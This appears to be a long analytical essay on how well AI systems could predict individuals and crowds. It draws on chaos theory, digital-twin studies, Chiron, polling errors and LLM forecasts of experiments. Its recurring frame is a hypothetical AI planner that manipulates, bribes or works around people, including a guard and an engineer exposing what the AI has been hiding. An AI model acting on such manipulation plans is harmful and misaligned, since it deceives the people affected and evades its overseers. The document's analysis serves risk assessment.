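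Other theories suggest that chaos is useful to the brain, or that the brain keeps it in check. The RIKEN researchers propose that chaos supplies the random variation a brain needs to work with probabilities. When they gave a simulated network information about an object's location, the order in which neurons fired could vary irregularly, and the information lay in how often each neuron fired over time. If real brains work like this, the result of a computation could be fairly stable even if the next impulse were impossible to predict. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes the idea that the brain stays at a boundary between order and disorder, where a signal neither dies out nor sets off every neuron. If errors grow only slowly at that boundary, λ would be close to zero and the horizon could be much longer than AI Impacts suggests.

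The argument applies to human behaviour only if chaos magnifies errors at every scale, from atoms through proteins and cells to the whole brain. If one of the scales in between is not chaotic, the atomic noise averages out there and never affects what the person does. AI Impacts says this chain is hard to demonstrate but thinks it likely exists in at least some part of the brain, some of the time.

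Even an unbroken chain wouldn't make every choice unpredictable. Nautilus describes a moth that turns away as soon as it hears a hunting bat. As the bat gets closer, the neurons that control the moth's flight fire more and more erratically until it tumbles about in the air. Nobody could predict its path, but it is easy to predict that it will flee. Similarly, if everything that a guard's neurons might do this afternoon ends with him going home at six, a planner who only needs him gone can ignore the chaos, even beyond the time the formula gives for when a forecaster loses the details.

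### Simulating someone in order to persuade them

Some people worry that an AI could simulate a particular person, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this is impossible if nobody can simulate the person accurately. For the same reason, it doubts that an AI could find a special image or text that reliably triggered a chosen response. It infers that people may be harder to manipulate than some AI safety arguments assume.

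The difficulty of simulating a brain depends on the level of detail needed. The estimates that AI Impacts collects run from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second if modelling neurons is enough, but reach 10⁴³ if the movements of individual molecules matter. In the worst case, a simulation would have to include quantum effects, and even then it would give only the probabilities of what the brain would do next.

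But persuading someone doesn't require a faithful copy of them. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post replies that people are easy to manipulate and that many human manipulators, none of them superintelligent, are already very good at it. The inference about persuasion seems weakest here. A con artist can succeed without knowing anything about his victims' neurons, because he knows that lonely people answer friendly letters and he writes to many of them. AI Impacts says that the obvious check would be to look at how well the most capable human brainwashing works, and that it hasn't done this.

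Chaos is a better objection to total control. To steer a chaotic system, someone has to keep correcting it before the errors grow too large. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to influence the weather, which would require new decisions every day. If the important errors come from atoms inside the brain, the corrections would have to be just as small and in the right place, which rules out controlling a person's every move through a screen. Another commenter on the post finds this mildly reassuring, because if a machine's influence on someone needed constant renewal, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear their mind. That would help against a slow campaign to change someone's beliefs, but not if the machine only needed a password that the person had already given it.

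### How much order is left to find

Critics who accept that chaos limits prediction still object that a simple form of the argument would rule out human planning too. The argument is that plans need predictions, chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them for long, so no machine could plan well enough to be dangerous. Yet people have planned well enough to build cities and go to the moon, by finding the parts of the world that are regular and relying on those. The critics conclude that what matters is how much regularity people have yet to find, and they see no good reason to assume that little is left.

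This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes a powerful AI impossible or harmless. It is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some predictions are out of reach. It also doesn't show that human behaviour in particular has much regularity left to find.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, similarly argues that even if prediction has limits, people may be far from reaching them. His evidence includes a forecasting contest in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. He notes that at least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

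If chaos alone had limited the ordinary forecasters, the horizon formula implies that tripling their horizon would have required cubing the ratio of Δ to δ. Someone whose initial error was a hundredth of the tolerable size would have had to reduce it to a millionth of that size. The superforecasters can hardly have known the state of the world that much more precisely, so the others were probably missing patterns that could be found.

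Sotala also argues that predictability depends partly on the predictor. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and he thinks individual behaviour may become more predictable in the same way. That is possible, but the weather is an awkward example, because forecasters have improved a great deal and still can't predict it more than a couple of weeks ahead.

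*Limits of the Technological Singularity* uses a chess experiment to argue that more thinking brings smaller and smaller rewards. Stockfish chose moves in 100 unfinished games, using longer and longer searches. Going from about 8 million positions to about a billion made it no more likely to find the best move. But the "best" move was the one Stockfish chose after a still longer search, so the test couldn't reveal moves that the program misjudges at every depth. The paper also mentions that AlphaZero, which judges positions with a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match. So although Stockfish had gained almost all it could from searching further, a program that judged positions differently could still do much better.

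The paper concludes that superintelligent machines would predict and plan only modestly better than people, and so would be unlikely to outwit them. But its own examples suggest that a modest lead can give a large advantage. It estimates that a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. It also says that a trader who could see five seconds further ahead than the others could dominate the market.

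A planner can also arrange things so that it doesn't need the impossible predictions. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the disks. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says that a superintelligence asked for a plan would simply produce one that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. AI Impacts itself lists removing the chaos, or making it irrelevant, among the reasons its argument may be weaker than it first looks, and suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to prefer a less chaotic world.

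A planner might rely less on unpredictable behaviour by choosing an official whose habits are well documented, or by offering her a contract so that her next move depends less on her mood. How far a planner could take this is uncertain, because there may be no predictable route, and the plan may depend on one particular person who is having a bad day. But chaos stops a plan only if the plan depends on something chaotic. Even if people's brains are sometimes chaotic, it doesn't follow that every useful plan depends on that chaos.

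### What nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that, even without chaos, nobody could predict the course of history scientifically. History depends heavily on what people come to know, he reasoned, and no scientific method can predict what they will know in the future, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. He thought the same limit applied to calculating machines, since no predictor can work out its own future results ahead of time.

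The argument is weaker when one side knows much more than the other. A maths teacher can't foresee her own discoveries, but she can foresee that her pupils will work out why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In the same way, an AI system that was far enough ahead of human scientists might foresee their next discoveries, although it couldn't foresee its own.

Popper's limit usually matters little for single choices. Whether the guard takes the money on Friday depends on his debts, his conscience and his fear of being caught, and hardly at all on future science. The exception is a choice that depends on a new idea, as when an engineer thinks of a test that exposes what the AI has been hiding. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His argument is mainly a problem for plans that take years, because in that time people may discover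 things the planner hasn't thought of.

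## How well can one person be predicted?

People don't always give the same answer when they are asked the same question twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans' attitudes, and repeated the questions two weeks later. On average, people gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, a measure known as test-retest reliability. The other fifth of the answers may have changed because people misread a question, had no firm view to begin with, or really changed their minds.

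### How 68 per cent becomes 85

Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could imitate each of these people. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on current issues. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the survey as that person would.

The first version of the study became known for its 85 per cent figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, stresses that this is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' accuracy at reproducing their own answers, not the share of answers the model got right. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and a model gets 68 per cent right, its relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

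This is partly fair, because nobody should expect a model to match an answer that the person wouldn't have given again. But it also makes weak predictors look strong. A revised version of the study, using the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures, which show how large the effect is.

| How the answers were predicted | Answers right | Divided by 79.5% | Progress from commonest answer to people's own consistency |
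|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone requires no knowledge of any individual, yet its relative accuracy is 75 per cent. The last column is more useful because it counts only what the model gains by telling people apart. On that measure, age, sex, race and similar facts add almost nothing, while the interview gets the model halfway to matching people's own consistency. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves didn't help at all, and the model that used it got 59.7 per cent of the answers right.

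A predictor's accuracy can exceed test-retest reliability, which people often treat as a ceiling. Suppose Ruth has no firm view on some question and says yes 80 per cent of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but someone who always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent of the time. Her answers match less often because both are random, whereas the predictor's fixed guess is compared with only one random answer.

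People's inconsistency also limits how well predictions can correlate with their answers. If chance affects each round of answers independently and to the same degree, the highest possible correlation between predictions and answers is the square root of the correlation between the two rounds. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the two rounds, so the highest correlation a predictor could reach is about 0.87.

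### The Columbia twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given data about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested digital twins on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), later published in *Science Advances*. They started with people who had already spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did.

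The new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, all of that person's earlier answers and asked it the same new questions. They registered the studies, the outcomes and the basic measures of success in advance, so they couldn't choose favourable ones after seeing the results.

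They used two main measures. One is accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the scale's range, so the accuracy is about 0.83. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so even a useless predictor gets a respectable score. When the person's real answer is in the middle of the scale, a random guess is off by a quarter of the range on average, which gives an average score of 0.75.

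The other measure is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which the researchers calculated separately for each outcome.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The gap between the first two accuracies is small enough to be chance. On a seven-point scale, a twin with all the data missed by about 1.5 points on average, and the model with no personal data missed by about 1.6. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers came from what GPT-4.1 could already say about people in general. (The model with no personal data has a correlation slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

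The extra data helped more with the correlation, but an average of 0.2 still explains only 4 per cent of the variation between people. The researchers compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

Even so, such predictions would help a planner a little in choosing whom to approach. Suppose the planner needs one of five people to agree, and 30 per cent of people would. If willingness follows a bell curve and the planner's predictions are as good as the twins', correlating with it at 0.2, the person it ranks first will agree about 38 per cent of the time, and so will still probably say no. With a correlation of 0.5, that figure would rise to just over half.

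Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the earlier answers improved the correlation without improving accuracy. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model given all the data might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss by one point each time, but the second puts the two people in the right order. On one such measure in the study, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

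### Five ways the twins went wrong

The researchers also describe five systematic distortions in the twins' answers. One is that the twins weren't individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which is known as under-dispersion. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without personal data (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they were meant to imitate (0.252). The model seems to have started from a general pattern of how people answer and adjusted too little for each person.

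A sensible forecaster would produce some under-dispersion. The baker who can't tell her customers apart forecasts 0.3 for all of them, so her forecasts don't vary at all. In general, the best straight-line predictions vary less than the real answers, and when the correlation is 0.2 they should vary only a fifth as much. Under-dispersion becomes a problem when somebody treats the twins as a sample of what people might do, because the unusual answers are missing. If a planner tried a request on a hundred twins and none of them reported it, the planner would be wrong to conclude that no real person would.

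The twins also relied on stereotypes. A news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* explains this as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one. The researchers had given the full twins hundreds of each person's other answers, but the twins' answers were still much closer to those of the model given only demographic facts (an average gap of 0.132 of the scale) than to those of the real people.

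The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suggest that such people may be better represented in the text the model learned from. A planner that predicts one group accurately may therefore be less accurate with another.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found online targeting less intrusive.

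Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not. They also did not show some well-known biases in how people choose, except in famous experiments. For example, people tend to stay with the default option. The twins did not do this in a new experiment but did so strongly in a classic one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. This is a good reason to distrust tests that reuse published experiments.

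Other models also predicted poorly. The researchers tried several, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the participants' earlier data, and Centaur, a model built to predict choices in psychology experiments. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random. The data were collected in the spring of 2025 and none of these models is recent any more, so the study can't show how well the newest models would do.

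### Why the interviews look better

Park and colleagues' 85 per cent is a relative accuracy, which explains part of its contrast with this study. The Columbia twins' makers first tested them on questions held back from the same survey, and reported a relative accuracy of 88 per cent and a raw accuracy of 72 per cent. That raw accuracy is slightly lower than the 74.8 per cent in Peng and colleagues' later study, which found the twins disappointing. The main change was that Peng and colleagues compared the twins with models that had less data, or none.

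The correlations aren't comparable either. According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study's first version calculated a correlation for each person across questions, while their own study calculated one for each question across people. If Ann answers three questions with 1, 4 and 6 and Ben answers them with 2, 4 and 7, predicting 1.5, 4 and 6.5 for both gives a correlation above 0.99 with each person's answers. Making those predictions requires knowing only that the first question gets low answers and the last gets high ones, and they don't help distinguish Ann from Ben.

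But the different statistics don't fully explain the difference in results. In the revised interview study, the interview raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points over demographic facts alone, while in the Columbia study more than 500 earlier answers barely raised accuracy. One likely reason is that the two teams asked about different subjects. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and similar subjects, and someone who talks about their life for two hours will probably reveal a lot about them. Peng and colleagues objected that they couldn't tell how far the interviews and the test questions overlapped. The revised version addresses this by removing questions that substantially overlapped with the interview or with one another, and the gain remains.

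The interviews did not help with choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own choices two weeks later. The models also chose the highest-earning option too often. These games are very different from bribery, but they resemble it more than a survey question about confidence in Congress does. If the same tendency carried over to bribery, an AI relying on these models would overestimate how many people would take a bribe.

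*Identity from the Outside* describes the original interview study as the strongest evidence so far that a model can capture a particular person, but says its test was narrow. The study compared recorded answers on questionnaires and tasks. It didn't test whether the imitation would convince people who know the person well, and it didn't follow anyone for years.

### A model trained on people

All the models discussed so far are general ones, trained mainly to be helpful and not to behave like particular people. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to do better by training a model called Chiron for that purpose. They started with an openly available language model and trained it on questionnaires, essays, blogs, social media posts and experiments. The training and test data together contain 288,307 records of people and about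 1.4 million separate answers and choices.

Chiron learns three tasks at once. It estimates traits such as anxiety or conscientiousness from a person's records, predicts answers the researchers held back, and produces sets of answers that match the averages and spread of real groups. Learning to measure traits is meant to give the model a compact description of each person, which should help it predict what they will do.

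In the test of individual prediction, Chiron got 50.4 per cent of the held-back answers right, averaged over 29 kinds of data. Three of the newest general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent. The scoring is stricter than in the Columbia study, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the twins' 0.748. A prediction of 6 when the person said 5 counts as wrong here but would score 0.83 in the Columbia study.

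Chiron's lead over the other models was smaller on kinds of data missing from its training for this task. That training included 25 of the 29 kinds, though with different people. On those, Chiron scored 52.2 per cent and the best of the other models 42.5. On the other four, the scores were 39.1 and 37.0 per cent. Most of Chiron's lead therefore seems to come from having seen how other people answered the same questionnaires. An AI attempting something new would not have those answers to learn from. Comparing Chiron's predictions with the most common answer to each question would help show how much of the rest comes from telling people apart.

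An AI might know a person only through their writing. Ye and colleagues had a model called Chiron read people's essays and posts and estimate traits such as anxiety, empathy and extraversion, then compared the estimates with the writers' own questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.39, against 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, so a stranger's writing reveals something about their traits but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

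Chiron did better with groups. In 15 experiments that were not part of its training, it predicted the direction of 90.5 per cent of the effects, compared with 78.6 to 83.3 per cent for the other models, and its estimates of the effects' sizes were far more accurate. The general models exaggerated the effects because their simulated people were too alike. Chiron scored lower on one measure, predicting whether an effect would be statistically significant. Ye and colleagues argue that models can score well on this measure by predicting that almost every effect is significant. Their figures support this, since Chiron correctly identified 14 results as not significant and the other models identified between 2 and 5.

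The paper is a new preprint, and the people who built Chiron also designed the tests. They have released the model and the data, so others can check the results. Until someone does, the modest lead on unfamiliar questionnaires is probably the best guide to what Chiron adds.

### What general knowledge is worth

If a model can predict people without any data about them, it must have learned something useful about people in general. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much. The model's "equivalent sample size" is the number of people researchers would need to study before an ordinary statistical method, trained only on data from those people, predicted as well as the language model.

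Researchers tested ChatGPT-4, now an old model, on an American household survey from 2021. For each respondent, they wrote a description such as "You are a 37-year-old male living in Tennessee", added facts about work, schooling, family, health and religion, and asked whether that person owned a home, drank or smoked, or what they earned per hour. They then trained two conventional methods on larger and larger samples from the same survey until these predicted as well as ChatGPT-4. The results are lower limits at 95 per cent confidence.

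| What the model predicted | Error | Equivalent sample size is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | about $12.50 | 17 to 20 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person |

The model was wrong slightly less often about smoking than about home ownership, yet its knowledge was worth hundreds of people for home ownership and possibly nothing for smoking. When one answer is much more common than the other, anyone can be right most of the time by always giving it, and that is presumably what happened with smoking. A low error rate therefore doesn't show how much the model knows.

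A planner can't first survey people to find out how often they take bribes, so general knowledge equivalent to several hundred observations would be valuable. But these results don't show how to tell in advance which subjects a model will estimate well. Gao and colleagues had to collect the real answers to find out that the model was good on houses and useless on cigarettes. Without such answers, a planner would struggle to judge how far to trust its own estimates.

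### Lives and routines

Predicting how someone's life will go is a different task from predicting their next answer, and researchers tried it well before current language models existed. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues asked researchers to predict six things about families when the child was 15, using data from a study that had followed American children from birth. The six included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers held back the real outcomes and scored the predictions against them.

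Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. *How 457 data scientists failed to predict life outcomes* (2020) adds that no entry explained more than a quarter of the variation in any outcome, and that the best predictions of school grades explained about a fifth.

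A fifth is still several times the Columbia twins' 4 per cent. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a life outcome isn't always harder to predict than an answer to an unusual question. Grades reflect years of work, so much of the day-to-day chance averages out, whereas an eviction may depend on one broken-down car or one impatient landlord.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on which technique it used. If poor methods were the only problem, we would expect different methods to fail on different families. The pattern suggests that something important about the families that were hard to predict was missing from the data, or happened to them later.

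Daily movement is much easier to predict. Most people sleep in the same bed tonight as last night and go to work at the same place on Tuesday as on Monday. Where Mr Hall will be at ten tomorrow morning can be predicted from where he was at ten on the last hundred working days, because his job, home and bus timetable keep his routine regular. Those days provide a base rate for him in particular. The Fragile Families Challenge had no such base rate for each family, because it predicted outcomes at age fifteen, which a child reaches only once. A forecast for tomorrow also leaves little time for anything to change.

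High accuracy of this sort can be less useful than it sounds. Suppose Mr Hall goes to work on 230 of 250 working days. Someone who always predicts that he will go is right 92 per cent of the time but misses all 20 days when he doesn't. That would be enough for a burglar who wants an empty house. But a planner whose scheme fails if Mr Hall stays at home even once needs to know when those 20 days will come, and can't learn that from his routine.

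### Poor models, missing facts or chance

A prediction about a person can fail for three reasons. The model may have made poor use of the data, the data may have lacked something important, or the person's behaviour may have been partly random. Better AI would fix the first problem and closer surveillance would fix the second, but nothing would fix the third.

Gao and colleagues use a standard formula that separates part of this:

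average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − μ)² + average of (μ − f)²

Y is what the person does, f is the prediction, and μ is the best possible prediction from the same data. The last term comes from the model, because it would disappear if f were as good as μ. Statisticians call the middle term irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for that set of data. Learning more about the person would change μ and might reduce the error, so the middle term includes error from missing facts as well as from real chance.

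If very different methods reach about the same accuracy with the same data, poor models are probably not the main problem. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees. Unlike the twins, it could learn from up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its average correlation was still below 0.29. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, so a better model might have improved the predictions somewhat. Still, over 500 earlier answers seem to contain only limited information about what people would do in the new studies.

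On the General Social Survey, different methods also got similar scores. A program similar to XGBoost got 72.6 per cent right from demographic facts and survey answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.8 per cent when it also had the interviews. An open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers reached 75.2 per cent. Training helped, but not much without good data. The same model, trained the same way but with only demographic facts, got 62.2 per cent.

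Researchers can measure how much chance affects people's answers by asking them the same question twice. If answers were so erratic that even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.2, the square-root rule implies that people's first and second answers would correlate at just 0.04. Answers about sharing an article or applying for a job are unlikely to be that close to pure noise. Repeating the 19 Columbia studies with the same people would settle it, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the twins' poor results. Missing facts are a better explanation, perhaps together with models that use the facts badly. Peng and colleagues suspect both that such behaviour is inherently hard to predict and that psychologists may need new ways of measuring people.

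Even a second round of answers can't fully separate chance from missing facts. If a woman shares a sum generously one week and keeps it the next, she may have acted at random, or she may have had an unexpected bill in between. A predictor given a record of the bill might have predicted the change. To distinguish chance from missing facts, researchers would have to question the same people many times, record what happened to them in the meantime, and see whether those records explained the changes. Chiron, for example, can't yet link changes to events in this way because it treats a person's records as a single snapshot without dates.

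All these tests also gave the predictor a fixed file. A con artist instead asks a question, watches the reaction and chooses the next question accordingly, and an AI in conversation could do the same. Researchers could test this by letting a model choose its own questions before predicting. If its accuracy kept rising as it asked more, missing facts would have been the main obstacle. If its accuracy levelled off well below the consistency of people's own choices, the main obstacle would probably be the model, or what people are able or willing to say about themselves.

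## Do differences between people cancel out in a crowd?

A baker can order the right amount of flour without knowing which neighbours will come in, because the chance events that keep one customer away are mostly unrelated to those that bring in another. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed that French courts recorded nearly the same number of crimes each year, although nobody could have predicted who would commit them.

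Lasting differences between people don't make the total harder to forecast either. Of the baker's thousand neighbours, 250 are regulars who each come in with probability 0.9, and the other 750 each come in with probability 0.1. If they come independently of one another, the daily total averages 300 and typically strays from that by nine or ten people. If all thousand came with probability 0.3 instead, the average would be the same, but the total would typically stray by 14 or 15. If 300 people always came and 700 never did, the total wouldn't vary at all.

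Lasting differences between people make a crowd's behaviour steadier, because less of what each person does is left to chance. This counts against the objection that people are unpredictable because they want different things. A crowd becomes hard to predict when its members change in the same direction at the same time.

### What averaging leaves behind

Statisticians have a formula for this. If n people's responses each have variance σ², and any two people's responses have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

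variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how far one person's response tends to fall from what the forecaster expected. ρ measures how correlated the forecaster's errors are across people. If ρ is positive and Ann's response is higher than expected, Ben's is slightly more likely to be higher than expected too.

The formula follows from the variance of the total, which is the sum of the n individual variances, each σ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different people. Dividing this by n² gives the variance of the average. As the crowd grows, the part containing n shrinks towards zero, but σ²ρ stays the same.

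Suppose a million people each say yes to something with probability 0.6. The variance for one person is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If they decide independently, the share who say yes has a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points, so a forecast of 60 per cent will almost never be off by more than a quarter of a point. If the correlation ρ between any two people's answers is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 5 points, a hundred times larger.

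| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 points | 5.14 points | 6.91 points |
| 10,000 | 0.49 points | 1.62 points | 4.92 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 1.55 points | 4.90 points |

In the last column, increasing the crowd from ten thousand people to a million makes it almost no more predictable. With a ρ of 0.01, a crowd of many thousands is about as unpredictable as 100 people who decide independently. In general, the equivalent number of independent people is 1/ρ, as long as the crowd is much larger than that.

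A ρ of 0.01 is small enough that it would be hard to notice in any one person. It would arise, for example, if good news raised everyone's probability of saying yes to 0.65 on half of all days and bad news lowered it to 0.55 on the rest. Private differences average out in a large crowd, but the effect of a shock that everyone shares, such as this news, does not. The office in an earlier example, where everyone was either in a rebellious mood or not, had a ρ of about 0.43.

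### The polls of 2020

Polls of the 2020 American presidential election shared an error, which averaging could not remove. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that all 66 surveys from the last two weeks had Joe Biden ahead, and that polls overstated his margin over Donald Trump by 3.9 points nationally. A poll of 1,000 people typically misses a candidate's lead by about 3 points by chance, depending on who answers. If 66 polls of that size had independent errors, their average would typically be off by only 0.4 points. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022), a report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, calls the error in the national vote the highest in 40 years.

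According to Social Science Space's *Survey Experts Still Scratching Heads Over Trump Biden Polling Fails* (2021), the polls overstated Biden's support whatever method pollsters used and however close to the election they polled. W. Joseph Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures, reports that the task force reviewed more than 2,800 polls. Its members speculated that some Republicans had been less willing than Democrats to be interviewed, but concluded that they could not determine the cause from the available data.

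An error of 3.9 points in the lead is about 2 points in each candidate's share. A correlation of only about 0.0015 between any two respondents' errors is enough to produce a typical error of that size in a very large sample. At that correlation, even a poll of the whole country would be no more accurate than a poll of about 660 independent respondents.

Correcting such an error is harder than it looks. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) gives the average errors across all offices for five elections.

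| Election | Average error in the polled margin |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points too good for Democrats |
| 2018 | 0.1 points too good for Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.6 points too good for Democrats |
| 2022 | 0.6 points too good for Republicans |
| 2024 | 2.7 points too good for Democrats |

A forecaster who took nearly 4 points off the Democrats' margin after 2016 and 2020 would have improved the forecast for 2024 but made the one for 2022 much worse. Polls may be biased only in years when Trump is on the ballot, which would fit all five results, but five elections are little evidence for such a rule.

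The 2020 polls were still right about the winner, because Biden's lead was larger than the error. A planner that only needs to know whether a crowd will be above or below a threshold can tolerate a shared error unless the crowd is close to that threshold.

### Predicting what a message will change

A shared shock causes less error in predictions of a treatment effect, the difference that an intervention makes to a group's average response. Researchers usually measure this effect by splitting people at random, showing a message to one half and comparing the two averages. Bad news that morning lowers both averages by about the same amount, so it barely changes the difference between them. Comparing two messages is therefore easier than polling, provided the news doesn't also change how well the messages work.

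Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict such differences. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, the researchers gave GPT-4 each experiment's design and answer scales, along with invented participants who had an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and outlook. GPT-4 then answered as those people might. The researchers averaged the simulated answers in each condition and treated the differences between conditions as the model's predictions.

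These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation was also high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results. The team's earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covers a slightly different collection of 476 effects and reports a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. A correlation of 0.85 accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation between effects, while the digital twins' 0.2 accounted for 4 per cent of the variation between people.

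GPT-4's predicted effects were nevertheless about twice as large as the real ones. People also overestimate the effects, according to taz. Anyone who knows this record can halve the model's predictions, much as a reader of Brier's rain forecasts could have corrected the stated probabilities, but the correction only works if the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that a model may correctly predict which of two messages works better without reliably predicting whether the difference is tiny or large. He also notes that predictions improved when the researchers combined the model's forecasts with people's, which suggests that the model and people make partly different mistakes.

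The correlations were lower for a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, and taz describes these 15 as field experiments. One reason for the lower correlations may be that a collection of separate experiments lets a forecaster score well by telling strong experiments from weak ones. If a megastudy tests twenty messages encouraging people to go to the gym, the forecaster has to distinguish between more similar interventions.

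Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a harmful use of GPT-4 by asking whether it could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID. Bickley warns that even if a model refuses to write such posts, it might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing list. An unscrupulous planner with many drafts could use this kind of help without knowing who will read the post.

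### When the model finds an effect that people don't show

Models of the same generation did less well in a separate test. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) randomly selected 50 articles from five psychology and management journals and reran their 156 experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 simulating the participants. Each rerun had as many participants as the original.

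The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the statistically significant main effects found in people. A main effect is the effect of a single factor, and it is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. The models reproduced 46 to 63 per cent of significant interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But when people had shown no significant main effect, the models still showed one 68 to 83 per cent of the time.

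In Cui and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's differences between conditions were on average 147 per cent larger than people's, and its answers within each condition varied 45 per cent less. Together, these patterns can easily produce false alarms, though the models might also sometimes detect small real effects that were lost in the noise of human answers, as Cui and colleagues suggest.

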